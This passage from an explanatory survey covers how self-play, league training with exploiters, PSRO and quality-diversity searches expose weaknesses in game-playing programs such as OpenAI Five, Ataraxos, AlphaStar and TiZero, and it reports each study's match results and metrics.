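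One of the developers' interventions in Dota 2 may not have been needed. At one stage the five heroes went everywhere together, which won fights but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. The developers began assigning heroes to different areas and penalising them for leaving. A later comparison found that this had little benefit, so self-play alone might have corrected the behaviour.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two games to top human players at The International, the main Dota tournament. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to eight times as much training compute. By then the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself.

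### The public tries to break OpenAI Five

OpenAI had reason to worry about unusual tactics. In 2017 its earlier one-on-one bot beat the professional player Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, but other players who then tried the bot found odd ways to beat it. One was to lure wave after wave of the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player around the map, which left the bot's tower without support until it fell. The bot had rarely, if ever, met this tactic in games against itself, because nobody normally plays that way.

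After the OG match, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days in an event called Arena. Irpan (2019) predicted beforehand that someone would find a "cheese strategy", a simple trick that the program would handle badly. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games and that OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

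The 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, sometimes before play had started. Without them, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99%. The true figure is probably between the two, since people often quit games they are losing.

The professional Thai team Alpha Red was the first human team to win, in a 45-minute game, as ONE Esports reported. One team won ten of the 42 games that humans won, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), and only three other teams won three in a row. Luck can't plausibly explain the ten wins, because a team with a 1% chance per game would need about a thousand games to win that many, and four days leave time for perhaps two hundred. The team was either far stronger than most or had found a method that worked repeatedly. We can't tell which from the score alone, and only a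 repeatable method would be an exploit in the usual sense.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI called Arena a massive test of whether the program was exploitable. PCGamesInsider.biz quotes him as saying that players had worked together to catalogue its weaknesses, but that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that human-programmed bots suffer from. The results support this narrower claim about easy exploits. If one team had found a trick that anyone could copy, other teams would probably have heard about it, and the program would have lost more and more games before the event closed.

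A harder exploit could easily have gone unnoticed, because the teams played an average of only 2.3 games each. GamesBeat reported that the games against humans totaled 10.7 years of play, about as much as OpenAI Five played in every twelve minutes of training.

OpenAI then trained a second program, called Rerun, from scratch under the final rules and settings. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for the first program, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Berner and colleagues stopped its training while it was still improving. As with AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world champions lost easily to another program trained in much the same way.

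### Stratego and hidden pieces

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other side's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it battles an enemy piece. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em.

Hidden pieces make predictable play dangerous in Stratego. If a player only ever advances strong pieces, the opponent will run from every advancing piece, even a weak one. Bluffing with weak pieces then works until the opponent starts to call the bluff, so a good player has to advance both strong and weak pieces in the right proportions. In chess and Go, a player can simply pick the move that leads to the best position. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a move in Stratego also depends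 on how the player would have acted with other pieces, because that affects what the opponent can infer.

DeepMind's program DeepNash was the first major attempt to learn Stratego by self-play, using the moving-snapshot method R-NaD. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, caution that many strong players had already left the site and that the remaining ones didn't know they were playing a bot. Those players had no reason to look for weaknesses and didn't know that a trick that worked once would keep working. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 games against human players and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. These opponents were both stronger and better informed, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed to its lower win rate.

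Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, trained on 163 million games against itself, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash. Training cost less than $8,000. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. As in AlphaZero, the training opponent is always the program's current version or one very close to it.

The rest of Ataraxos's training differs from AlphaZero's. AlphaZero searches before every training move and teaches the network to imitate the search, whereas Ataraxos draws its training moves from the network without search and makes the moves that led to wins more likely. To keep the policy from cycling between strategies, the training uses a fixed-reference penalty of the kind Savcı tested. The reference policy picks a movable piece at random and then a random move for it. The training also limits how much each update can change the policy. Both the penalty and the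 updates start large and shrink as training continues.

The program stayed weak when Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too slowly. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos searches only during real matches. A third network, trained on the self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples many possible arrangements of those pieces, plays each candidate move forward with its own network moving for both sides, and adjusts its move probabilities based on the results. It then picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities, which keeps its play unpredictable.

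A test of this search shows the danger of practising only against oneself. The search normally includes a penalty for straying from what the trained network would play. The network had an Elo rating of 2,095 without search and 2,218 with the full search. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, far below that of the network alone. They attribute this to the search finding moves that exploited the network's own quirks but failed against other opponents.

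The ratings suggest that the network that guesses hidden pieces matters less than Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) claims. That article, a summary of an Ars Technica report from October 2026, calls the network the key advantage. With guesses based on an opponent who plays at random, the search still reached a rating of 2,148, only 70 points below the full version. Sokota and colleagues call the matching of penalty and update size their core innovation.

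The main test of Ataraxos was a series of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player in history. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Unlike DeepNash's online opponents, Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had three weeks to prepare between games. His fee included $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Another former champion thought these conditions put the program at a large disadvantage. Visitors to the 2025 World Championship then won 2 of 40 games against it. Even an equilibrium policy loses some games when luck and bluffing play a part, so the occasional loss does not indicate a flaw.

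Niemeijer came closer to beating Ataraxos in Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces a side. Ataraxos without search won their 50-game series 26–21 with 3 draws. With search, it won a second series 31–14 with 5 draws, even though Niemeijer had already had 50 games to study its setups and style.

Sokota and colleagues needed damping, but games with hidden information do not always seem to require it. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain self-play for a real-time strategy game in which much of the map is hidden. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their program came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those players still won 26% and 36% of their games, so the result shows superhuman strength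 but does not show how close the policy is to an equilibrium.

### What a match result measures

One match measures what a single opponent won, so it can only set a lower limit on exploitability. Counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, these matches give the following averages:

| Program under test | Opponent | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | −0.28 |
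| DeepNash | Players at the 2023 championship | −0.36 |
| Ataraxos, full Stratego | Niemeijer | −0.70 |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days | AlphaZero | +0.20 |
| OpenAI Five | Rerun | at least +0.96 |
| Original AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | +1.00 |

The negative numbers put no useful limit on exploitability, which can't be below zero anyway. Ataraxos would get the same −0.70 from this match whether it was unbeatable or had a flaw that Niemeijer never found. The large positive numbers show that a program can be beaten, but the winners in those cases were simply better players.

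A long run of wins does show that a system is strong against the kind of opponent it has played. A human team that plays OpenAI Five twice will almost certainly lose both games. Stockfish picks the moves it rates best against strong replies. It would not give up a rook to reach a position that AlphaZero misjudges, because it has no way to detect such a position.

Niemeijer came closest to being an opponent who looks for a flaw, because he faced a program that did not change, had time to prepare and earned money for each win. But 20 games are very few for finding a weakness that might depend on a long series of moves no good player would normally try. A program learning to beat a frozen copy of Ataraxos could lose a million games while looking for such a weakness.

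## Training opponents to expose weaknesses: StarCraft II and population methods

Niemeijer could only look for flaws in a finished program. Some researchers would rather use opponents to find flaws during training, while the learner can still fix them. They doubt that past versions of the learner can do this, because those versions share its habits and gaps. They think some opponents should train only to expose the learner's flaws, even if those opponents would lose to almost anyone else.

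DeepMind took this approach with AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. Its 2019 paper, *AlphaStar*, compares this to practising with friends. A helpful friend exposes the flaws in the other player's game rather than trying to beat every possible opponent. DeepMind had first tried fictitious self-play, which trains against a mixture of all past versions, but found that it did not produce strong agents and concluded that "playing to win is insufficient".

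In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and attack each other in real time, and each sees only what their own units can see. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Some units beat others in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind argues that ordinary training narrows a learner's play because some strategies are easier to improve than others. The learner practises the easier strategies, so the others fall behind and look worse than they really are. It then abandons those strategies and so stops practising against them too.

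### The AlphaStar league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. An exploiter trains only to beat a particular policy or group of policies. Each agent periodically adds a frozen copy of itself to the league, which accumulated almost 900 copies over 44 days. Only the main agents play in public at the end.

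| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Beat everyone | Beat the current main agents | Find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |
| **Opponents** | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen copies; 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and old main exploiters | Current main agents, or often their older copies if it wins under 20% of games | All frozen copies |
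| **Adds a copy** | Every 2 billion steps | When it wins over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | When it wins over 70% of games against the whole league, or after 2 billion steps |
| **Reset** | Never | After every copy | After a copy, one time in four |

A reset returns the exploiter to a network that has learned only from human games. Learning to win again from there may lead it to a different flaw. The exploiter doesn't need to be robust, so it may win with a trick that any prepared opponent would stop. Once a copy of it joins the league, the main agent keeps facing the trick until it learns the defence.

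### Playing the opponents that still win

With hundreds of frozen copies in the league, a main agent would waste most of its games if it chose opponents at random, because it already beats nearly all of them. AlphaStar instead gives each opponent a weight that depends on x, the learner's win rate against it. The chance of meeting an opponent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The usual weight is

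(1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates the games more on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues do not give the value of p. An open-source version of the league, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, uses a setting called "squared", which corresponds to p = 2. The table shows how a learner would divide its games among three opponents.

| Learner's win rate | Equal shares | Weight 1 − x | Weight (1 − x)² | Weight x(1 − x) |
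|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The weight in the last column is highest for opponents of about the learner's own level. AlphaStar uses it for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling, because a learner that loses every game gets little information about what to change.

The weighting matters most when a rare opponent has found a flaw. Suppose the learner wins 90% of its games against each of 99 ordinary opponents but only 10% against one exploiter. With equal shares, the exploiter appears in 1% of games, and a learner that ignores it still has a high average win rate. With squared weights, it appears in 45% of games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a move from maximising the average result towards maximising the worst one, which is closer to what robustness means. Like OpenAI Five's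 scheme, though, the weighting can't add a strategy that nobody in the pool uses, so AlphaStar relied on exploiters to find new ones.

### What the exploiters took from human games

Exploiters, like any other learner, struggle to learn plans that work only when complete. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it does worse than before, and using them well takes thousands of precise steps.

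AlphaStar got around this by learning from people. Each agent first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Later training penalised it for departing from the imitation network's behaviour. This resembles the fixed-reference penalty in regularised self-play, with human play as the reference policy. In some games, the main agents also received extra reward for following a strategy sampled from the human records, such as a particular order of buildings.

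To measure what each of these contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained main agents without exploiters on a single map, with Protoss on both sides. With no human data, the agent reached an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Imitation alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network reached 1,020, adding the penalty raised this to 1,400, and adding the human strategies raised it to 1,540. The league's strategies therefore came partly from human play. DeepMind thinks that even a diverse league would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge.

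### How much the exploiters helped

Vinyals and colleagues compared three leagues in the same small setting. They calculated the main agent's rating and relative population performance, which is the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using its best mixture of agents.

| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
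| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped. By the paper's rating formula, the 284-point difference between the first and last leagues means the better main agent would win about two games in three. However, the opponents used to calculate the ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, and this may favour a main agent that has practised against similar agents. The larger leagues also had more agents learning at once, so they probably used more computing power in total.

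Plain self-play does better in a second comparison, which does not include exploiters. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
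| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play gained far more strength than either method that used only past versions, and it came within 21 points of the combination. It did forget, but its worst result of 46% was close to an even match, unlike the total defeats in the four-move game. In this experiment, playing current opponents made the agent strong, and playing past versions mainly protected it against forgetting.

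Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 hand-picked strategies kept out of the league's training. The main agents did better against these as training went on, while the main exploiters' performance fell. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs of growing robustness. The first is good evidence, but the second could also mean that the exploiters were becoming too weak to find the remaining flaws.

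### AlphaStar against people

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. In its final test it won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 each as Terran and Zerg. Its ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest division. The 29 losses don't reveal a flaw on their own, since the service pairs players of similar strength. Vinyals and colleagues say the test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand exploitation in repeated play. Its opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and could not come back to try the same idea again.

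In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar won all ten games against the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, although TLO was not playing his usual race. MaNa then beat a prototype version that had to move a camera around the map as people do. DeepMind quotes him as saying that a professional could still spot some weaknesses in the final version.

One of these weaknesses shows up in the recorded Battle.net games. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds gun towers next to the opponent's base early in the game. The defender has to notice the towers quickly, but AlphaStar rarely sent units to look for them. DeepMind had included a cannon rush among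 its 17 test strategies, but an agent trained to imitate a strategy may have been a weaker test than a person who plays it well.

### Later leagues

Teams that rebuilt the league with less computing power had trouble keeping the exploiters strong enough. After an exploiter is reset to a policy that imitates human players, it has to catch up with a main agent that never stops training. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), giving exploiters as many training steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days per reset. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up, and the gap widened as training went on. Later research has looked for more efficient ways to train exploiters, including a method proposed in *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) that needs less data.

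Huang and colleagues also found that the exploiters in their own copy of AlphaStar gradually stopped beating the main agent. They thought free exploration had become too hard, so their program, ROA-Star, guides each exploiter toward particular strategies. One new kind of exploiter starts from the current main agent and refines a strategy with which the main agent often wins. The other starts from the imitation network and learns a human strategy that the main agent carries out badly. ROA-Star's agents also learn to predict what the opponent is building out of sight, and earn a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

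Huang and colleagues took the main agents from five versions of the league after five days of training, played them against each other, and recorded each one's worst result.

| League | Main agent's lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| Exploiters given random human strategies | 12% |
| Exploiters given chosen strategies | 21% |
| Prediction and scouting only | 19% |
| Chosen strategies, prediction and scouting (ROA-Star) | 50% |

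Scouting helped almost as much as better exploiters, and the two together did far better than either alone. Scouting helps because a program can't use a defence it has learned against gun towers if it never looks for them. After ten days, ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any agent from either league was 44%, while the AlphaStar copy's was 1%. The original AlphaStar might have done better, because the copy had much less computing power and half of the test opponents came from a league that only ROA-Star had trained in.

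Huang and colleagues then invited three professionals to play 20 games each against ROA-Star and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with each of the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that none of the three found a strategy that could beat it consistently. But ROA-Star led all three at first, and its win rate fell as they learned more about it, so it must have lost more of the later games than it won against the two players it drew with.

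League training has not removed easily exploited weaknesses from agents in simpler games either. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark for fighting games, includes a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters on each side. Its videos show people beating the trained models with a simple strategy.

### Policy-space response oracles

AlphaStar's designers chose the three roles and their percentages by judgement. An older method calculates which opponents the next agent should face. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call it policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It is a population method, which means that it keeps a set of policies and adds new ones as responses to mixtures of the old. It starts with one policy that plays at random and repeats four steps:

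1. Play every policy in the set against every other, and enter the average results in a payoff table.
2. Treat the table as a one-move game in which each "move" is the choice of a whole policy, and solve it to get a mixture.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the set.

The rule for the second step determines the training method. If all the weight goes to the newest policy, the learner learns to beat only the latest version and may cycle through the same strategies. Equal weights give fictitious play. If the mixture is an equilibrium of the table, the method is double oracle, which H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003.

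The four-move game with Rock, Paper, Scissors and Well takes only a few rounds of double oracle:

| Policies in the table | Equilibrium of the table | Exploitability in the full game | Best response to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 1/4 | Paper |
| Random, Paper | Paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Random, Paper, Scissors | Random 2/3, Paper 1/6, Scissors 1/6 | 1/6 | Well |
| Random, Paper, Scissors, Well | Paper, Scissors, Well, 1/3 each | 0 | None |

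Three best responses are enough to reach the unbeatable mixture, whereas fictitious play was still slightly exploitable after 10,000 rounds. Exploitability can rise along the way, as the second row shows. Paper beats the random player, so the mixture puts all its weight on Paper, which loses every round to Scissors. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) describes this problem and changes how the method chooses its mixture, so that stopping early is less risky.

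Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game if every best response is exact. If some policy does better against the current mixture than the value of the game, it can't already be in the set, because the mixture is an equilibrium of the table and nothing in the table beats it. Each round therefore adds a new policy until no such policy exists, at which point the mixture is unbeatable. The process must end because there are finitely many deterministic policies. In the worst case, as Lanctot and colleagues note, it has to add all of them first, and that would be hopeless for a game like chess.

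### When the best response is only approximate

The proof depends on the third step. In a large game, the new policy comes from reinforcement learning, which may miss a policy that beats the mixture. Suppose the training in the third row of the table fails to find Well. Paper, Scissors and the random policy all break even against the mixture, so the method appears to have finished. The exploitability calculated from the payoff table is zero, but the true value is 1/6.

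Recent work still relies on this assumption. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that its version of PSRO keeps the convergence guarantee, provided that every best response is exact. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) gives a formula for what can go wrong otherwise:

full exploitability = exploitability within the set + gap

The gap is how much more an exact best response would win than the best policy already found, summed over the two players. Measuring it requires an exact best response, or one with a known margin of error. Even if the set contains every policy needed for some equilibrium, the mixture that the method reports may still be exploitable.

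Lanctot and colleagues saw approximation errors in Leduc poker, where exact exploitability is easy to calculate. At first, PSRO improved faster than Heinrich and Silver's neural version of fictitious play, but it then levelled off, and the older method ended with a less exploitable policy. Lanctot and colleagues think this was because PSRO picks a whole policy at the start of each hand, while the older method learns a more accurate average for situations late in a hand. PSRO won more from weak fixed opponents, so it seems to have traded some safety for better exploitation.

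They also tested how closely learners adapt to the partners they train with. Two agents learned together in a simple game of laser tag, and then each played with an agent from another run of the same experiment. With these new partners, the players' combined score was 34% lower on the smallest map and 72% lower on another. A faster, approximate version of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15%. This supports the idea that agents learn narrow habits when they always train with the same opponent. But the scores add both players' points, so they don't measure which player would win.

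*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) points out that a league's main agent tries to beat every agent in the population, while PSRO trains each new policy only against the mixture of opponents that its calculation selects. A league therefore gives the main agent more varied practice, but there is no proof that league training ends at an equilibrium.

### Strength, circles and the outcomes a population covers

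Whether a learner needs any of this depends on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that the payoff between policies v and w always splits into two parts:

payoff(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

The first part, f(v) − f(w), is transitive because every policy has a rating f, and the policy with the higher rating wins. The second part, c, is cyclic, meaning that each policy's wins and losses under c cancel out when averaged over all opponents.

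In the four-move game, each move's rating is its average result against all four moves, which is 1/4 for Paper and Well and −1/4 for Rock and Scissors. Based on ratings alone, Paper should beat Scissors by 1/2, but it loses by 1. The cyclic part for this pair is therefore −3/2, which outweighs the difference in strength.

When the cyclic part is zero, plain self-play works very well, because any policy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. Self-play also provides opponents of equal strength, which are the most useful because a learner gets almost no information from games it nearly always wins. When the cyclic part is large, a policy that learns to beat the latest version may get worse against other opponents.

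For such games, Balduzzi and colleagues suggest improving a whole population instead of looking for one best agent. They list each agent's results against all the others, then consider every list of results that a mixture of the agents could produce. They call this set the population's "gamescape". It grows when the population gains an agent that beats some mixture no agent could beat before. A second copy of Scissors does not enlarge it, because the copy gets the same results as the first.

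To enlarge it, they train each useful agent only against those it already beats or draws with. This is the opposite of AlphaStar's weighting, which sends a main agent back to the opponents that beat it. Balduzzi and colleagues explain the difference with a game in which each policy is a point v = (v₁, v₂) in a disc and the payoff is

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

A best response to v has a payoff equal to v's distance from the centre times the disc's radius. The centre is therefore the only policy that no other policy can beat, but it beats none of them. Policies near the edge form rock-paper-scissors cycles with the most decisive wins. If each of three such policies trains against the one that beats it, all three move towards the centre. They become harder to exploit, which suits a search for one robust policy, but they cover a smaller range of outcomes. If each instead trains against the one it beats, all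 three move outwards and become better as a group at exploiting others, which suits a search for many ways to win.

The same game shows why such a collection can reach an equilibrium and still be incomplete. Any three policies that surround the centre can be mixed to play like the centre, so double oracle stops there, even if policies further out would win more from a predictable opponent. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, either player can force a draw at any time, so the equilibrium is easy to find, but finding it leaves all the interesting strategies undiscovered.

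They compared the methods in Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. Their method did best and self-play did worst, but self-play entered only its final agent, while the others entered whole populations. This put self-play at a disadvantage, because any fixed division of the coins loses to one that gives up the area with the opponent's largest pile and places more coins than the opponent in the other two. Much of self-play's disadvantage came from discarding its earlier agents. When it kept them all, it slightly outperformed both double oracle and the population form of fictitious play in Blotto, though it remained last in a second game.

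DeepMind seems to have moved from a mixture of policies towards a single policy. In *AlphaStar*, Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019) analysed the version of the system announced in January 2019. Its final agent was a mixture of the least exploitable members of its population. Some members of the population had special goals, such as building extra units of one type or beating one particular rival. The version that reached Grandmaster used a single network for each race.

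### Why the circles should be widest at middling skill

Most real games have both a transitive and a cyclic part, and the balance between them may change as players improve. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proposes that many games have the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much strategies beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow near the equilibrium and near the worst possible play, and wide in between. Tests on nine real games found this shape.

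The narrowing at the upper end follows from the definition of exploitability. If a policy's exploitability is 0.05, no opponent beats it by more than 0.05 on average, so policies at that level can form only circles in which every win is very small. Policies at the lower end lose to almost every opponent, so they have few wins from which to form a circle. Policies in between can carry out a plan that beats some opponents, but still have weaknesses that another plan can exploit.

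If this is right, plain self-play is most at risk at middle skill levels, where a learner can keep finding ways to beat its last version without improving overall. A varied population helps there because a new policy has to deal with many plans at once. At higher skill levels, beating the latest version is better evidence of progress. AlphaStar fits this picture. Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Starting from human games may also have let the main agents skip some of the middle levels, since imitation alone put them above 84% of human players.

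*JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where circles were most common among strategies that won between 40% and 60% of their games. This is partly because a strategy needs both a win and a loss to belong to a circle of three, so one that wins 95% of its games can belong only to circles that include one of the few opponents that beat it.

The argument for self-play at high skill also depends on how one measures skill. The circles must shrink near an equilibrium, but neither a high rating nor a run of wins proves that a program is near one. For example, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster but still lost easily to the cannon rush.

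## Searching for every way to win

DeepMind chose AlphaStar's 17 test strategies by hand. Some researchers would rather have a computer search for such strategies and keep every one that works, so that anyone judging or defending a system has a list of ways to beat it. In *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) call this "illuminating" a problem, which means finding the best solution of each kind.

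### Many ways to beat one goalkeeper

Electronic Arts needed a list of the tricks that beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper too easily in its ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers look for these tricks, but they have to start again whenever the developers change the game. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, first trained an attacking player with ordinary reinforcement learning, 20 times from different random starts. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and the other eleven with a backhand from the right. Each run settled on one shot because a learner that already scores reliably gains nothing from a second way to score.

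Fuchs and colleagues then trained attackers one after another, giving each no reward for goals similar to those of earlier attackers. Two goals counted as similar if they were scored with the same type of shot from positions within two metres of each other. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one computer and produced the two original strategies and eight more. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

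The rule about shot type and distance is a simple behaviour descriptor, a set of measurements used to decide whether two solutions behave differently. Quality diversity methods search for many good solutions that behave differently from one another.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, one of the most widely used quality-diversity methods, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a score and a few measurements of behaviour. For a chess program, they suggest the share of games won as the score, and aggressiveness and speed of play as the measurements. Dividing each measurement into ten ranges would give a grid of 100 cells, from slow and cautious to fast and aggressive. Each cell holds the highest-scoring program found so far with that behaviour, called an elite, and the filled cells make up the archive.

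The search works as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions, measure the score and behaviour of each, and put each in its cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly altered copy of its elite, or combine two elites.
3. Measure the new solution's score and behaviour.
4. If its cell is empty, or if it scores higher than the elite there, put it in the cell. Otherwise throw it away.
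5. Repeat from step 2 until the time or computing budget runs out.

A solution competes only with others that behave similarly. A chess program that wins 30% of its games stays in the archive if no equally slow and cautious program wins more. Keeping mediocre solutions can also help the search, because a small change to one may produce an excellent solution for a different cell. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all cells together found better solutions for each cell than searching each one separately. This approach may help find plans that work only when complete, because the archive can keep a half-finished plan as long as it behaves differently from the rest.

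Suppose MAP-Elites searches for single moves that beat a player who always chooses Rock. If the descriptor is the move itself, the archive ends up with Paper and Well at a score of 1, Rock at 0 and Scissors at −1. If the descriptor is only whether a move beats Rock, Paper and Well share a cell. Their scores are equal, so the archive keeps whichever the search finds first and leaves out the other.

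The usual measures do not show the loss. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists three of them: coverage (the share of cells filled), the QD-score (the sum of the elites' scores), and the best single score. Both descriptors give 100% coverage and a best score of 1. The QD-score is also the same, at 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1 with the first descriptor and 1 + 0 = 1 with the second, whose archive holds one winning move and Rock.

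### Mapping a football program's mistakes

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to look for weaknesses in TiZero, then the strongest program for the eleven-a-side game in Google Research Football. TiZero had trained for 45 days, partly by self-play. The paper's method, MADRID, keeps the policy fixed and varies the starting situation.

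Each solution is a list of starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players. The descriptor is the ball's position, which falls into one of 160 areas of the pitch. MADRID makes a separate map for each of 51 reference policies, of which three are the game's built-in bots and 48 are earlier versions of TiZero.

The reference policies are there because conceding a goal from a hopeless position is not a mistake. MADRID looks for positions in which another policy would have done better than TiZero, and scores each position by its estimated regret:

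regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V(A, B) is +1 if A scores first, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps (a full game has 3,000). If neither side scores when TiZero plays itself from some position, but a built-in bot scores against TiZero from there, the regret is 1. The true regret compares TiZero with a perfect policy, so it is at least as large.

TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on average in random positions, so finding its mistakes required a search. Altering positions already in the archive worked better than drawing new ones at random. The weaker reference policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, and scored against TiZero in about 70% of them.

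Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst cases and described eleven weaknesses. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot at its own goal. Its players always sprinted, which made them bad at stopping an opponent who moved slowly with the ball. In one example, such an opponent walked past three defenders and scored. Most of the reference policies were earlier versions of TiZero, so TiZero had often played these positions better earlier in training.

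The percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. The football simulation is partly random, each estimate of regret averages only four repetitions, and the archive keeps the highest estimates, some of which will be high by chance. MADRID can also place players anywhere and does not test whether an opponent could create these positions, so some of the mistakes may not hurt TiZero in real games. The trouble with slow runners looks the easiest to exploit, because it depends on how the opponent moves and not only on where the players start.

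*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2025) treats diagnosis and training as separate tasks. One chapter trains agents to be robust by giving them difficult opponents and settings, and another uses MADRID to diagnose a program that other people had already trained. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes a similar diagnosis in robotics, searching for varied environments in which robot-control models often fail. The search counts only the highest failure rate in each cell, so finding many versions of the same failure doesn't improve the result.

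### When both sides can change

TiZero and the hockey goalkeeper stay the same throughout these searches. If the developers repair the goalkeeper, the old list may no longer apply. One can search for strategies on both sides, but Anne and colleagues (2026) point out that MAP-Elites then has two difficulties.

Each side gets a score between 0 and 1, and the two scores add up to 1, so a score depends on the opponent as well as the player. A cat that scores 0.9 may be excellent at catching mice, or it may have met a mouse that was easy to catch. If MAP-Elites compared cats that had met different mice, it could replace a good cat with a worse one that had chased an easier mouse.

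The behaviour also depends on both players. A cat that always runs towards the mouse moves in a straight line if the mouse stands still and in a curve if the mouse circles. The cat's strategy alone therefore doesn't determine which cell it belongs in.

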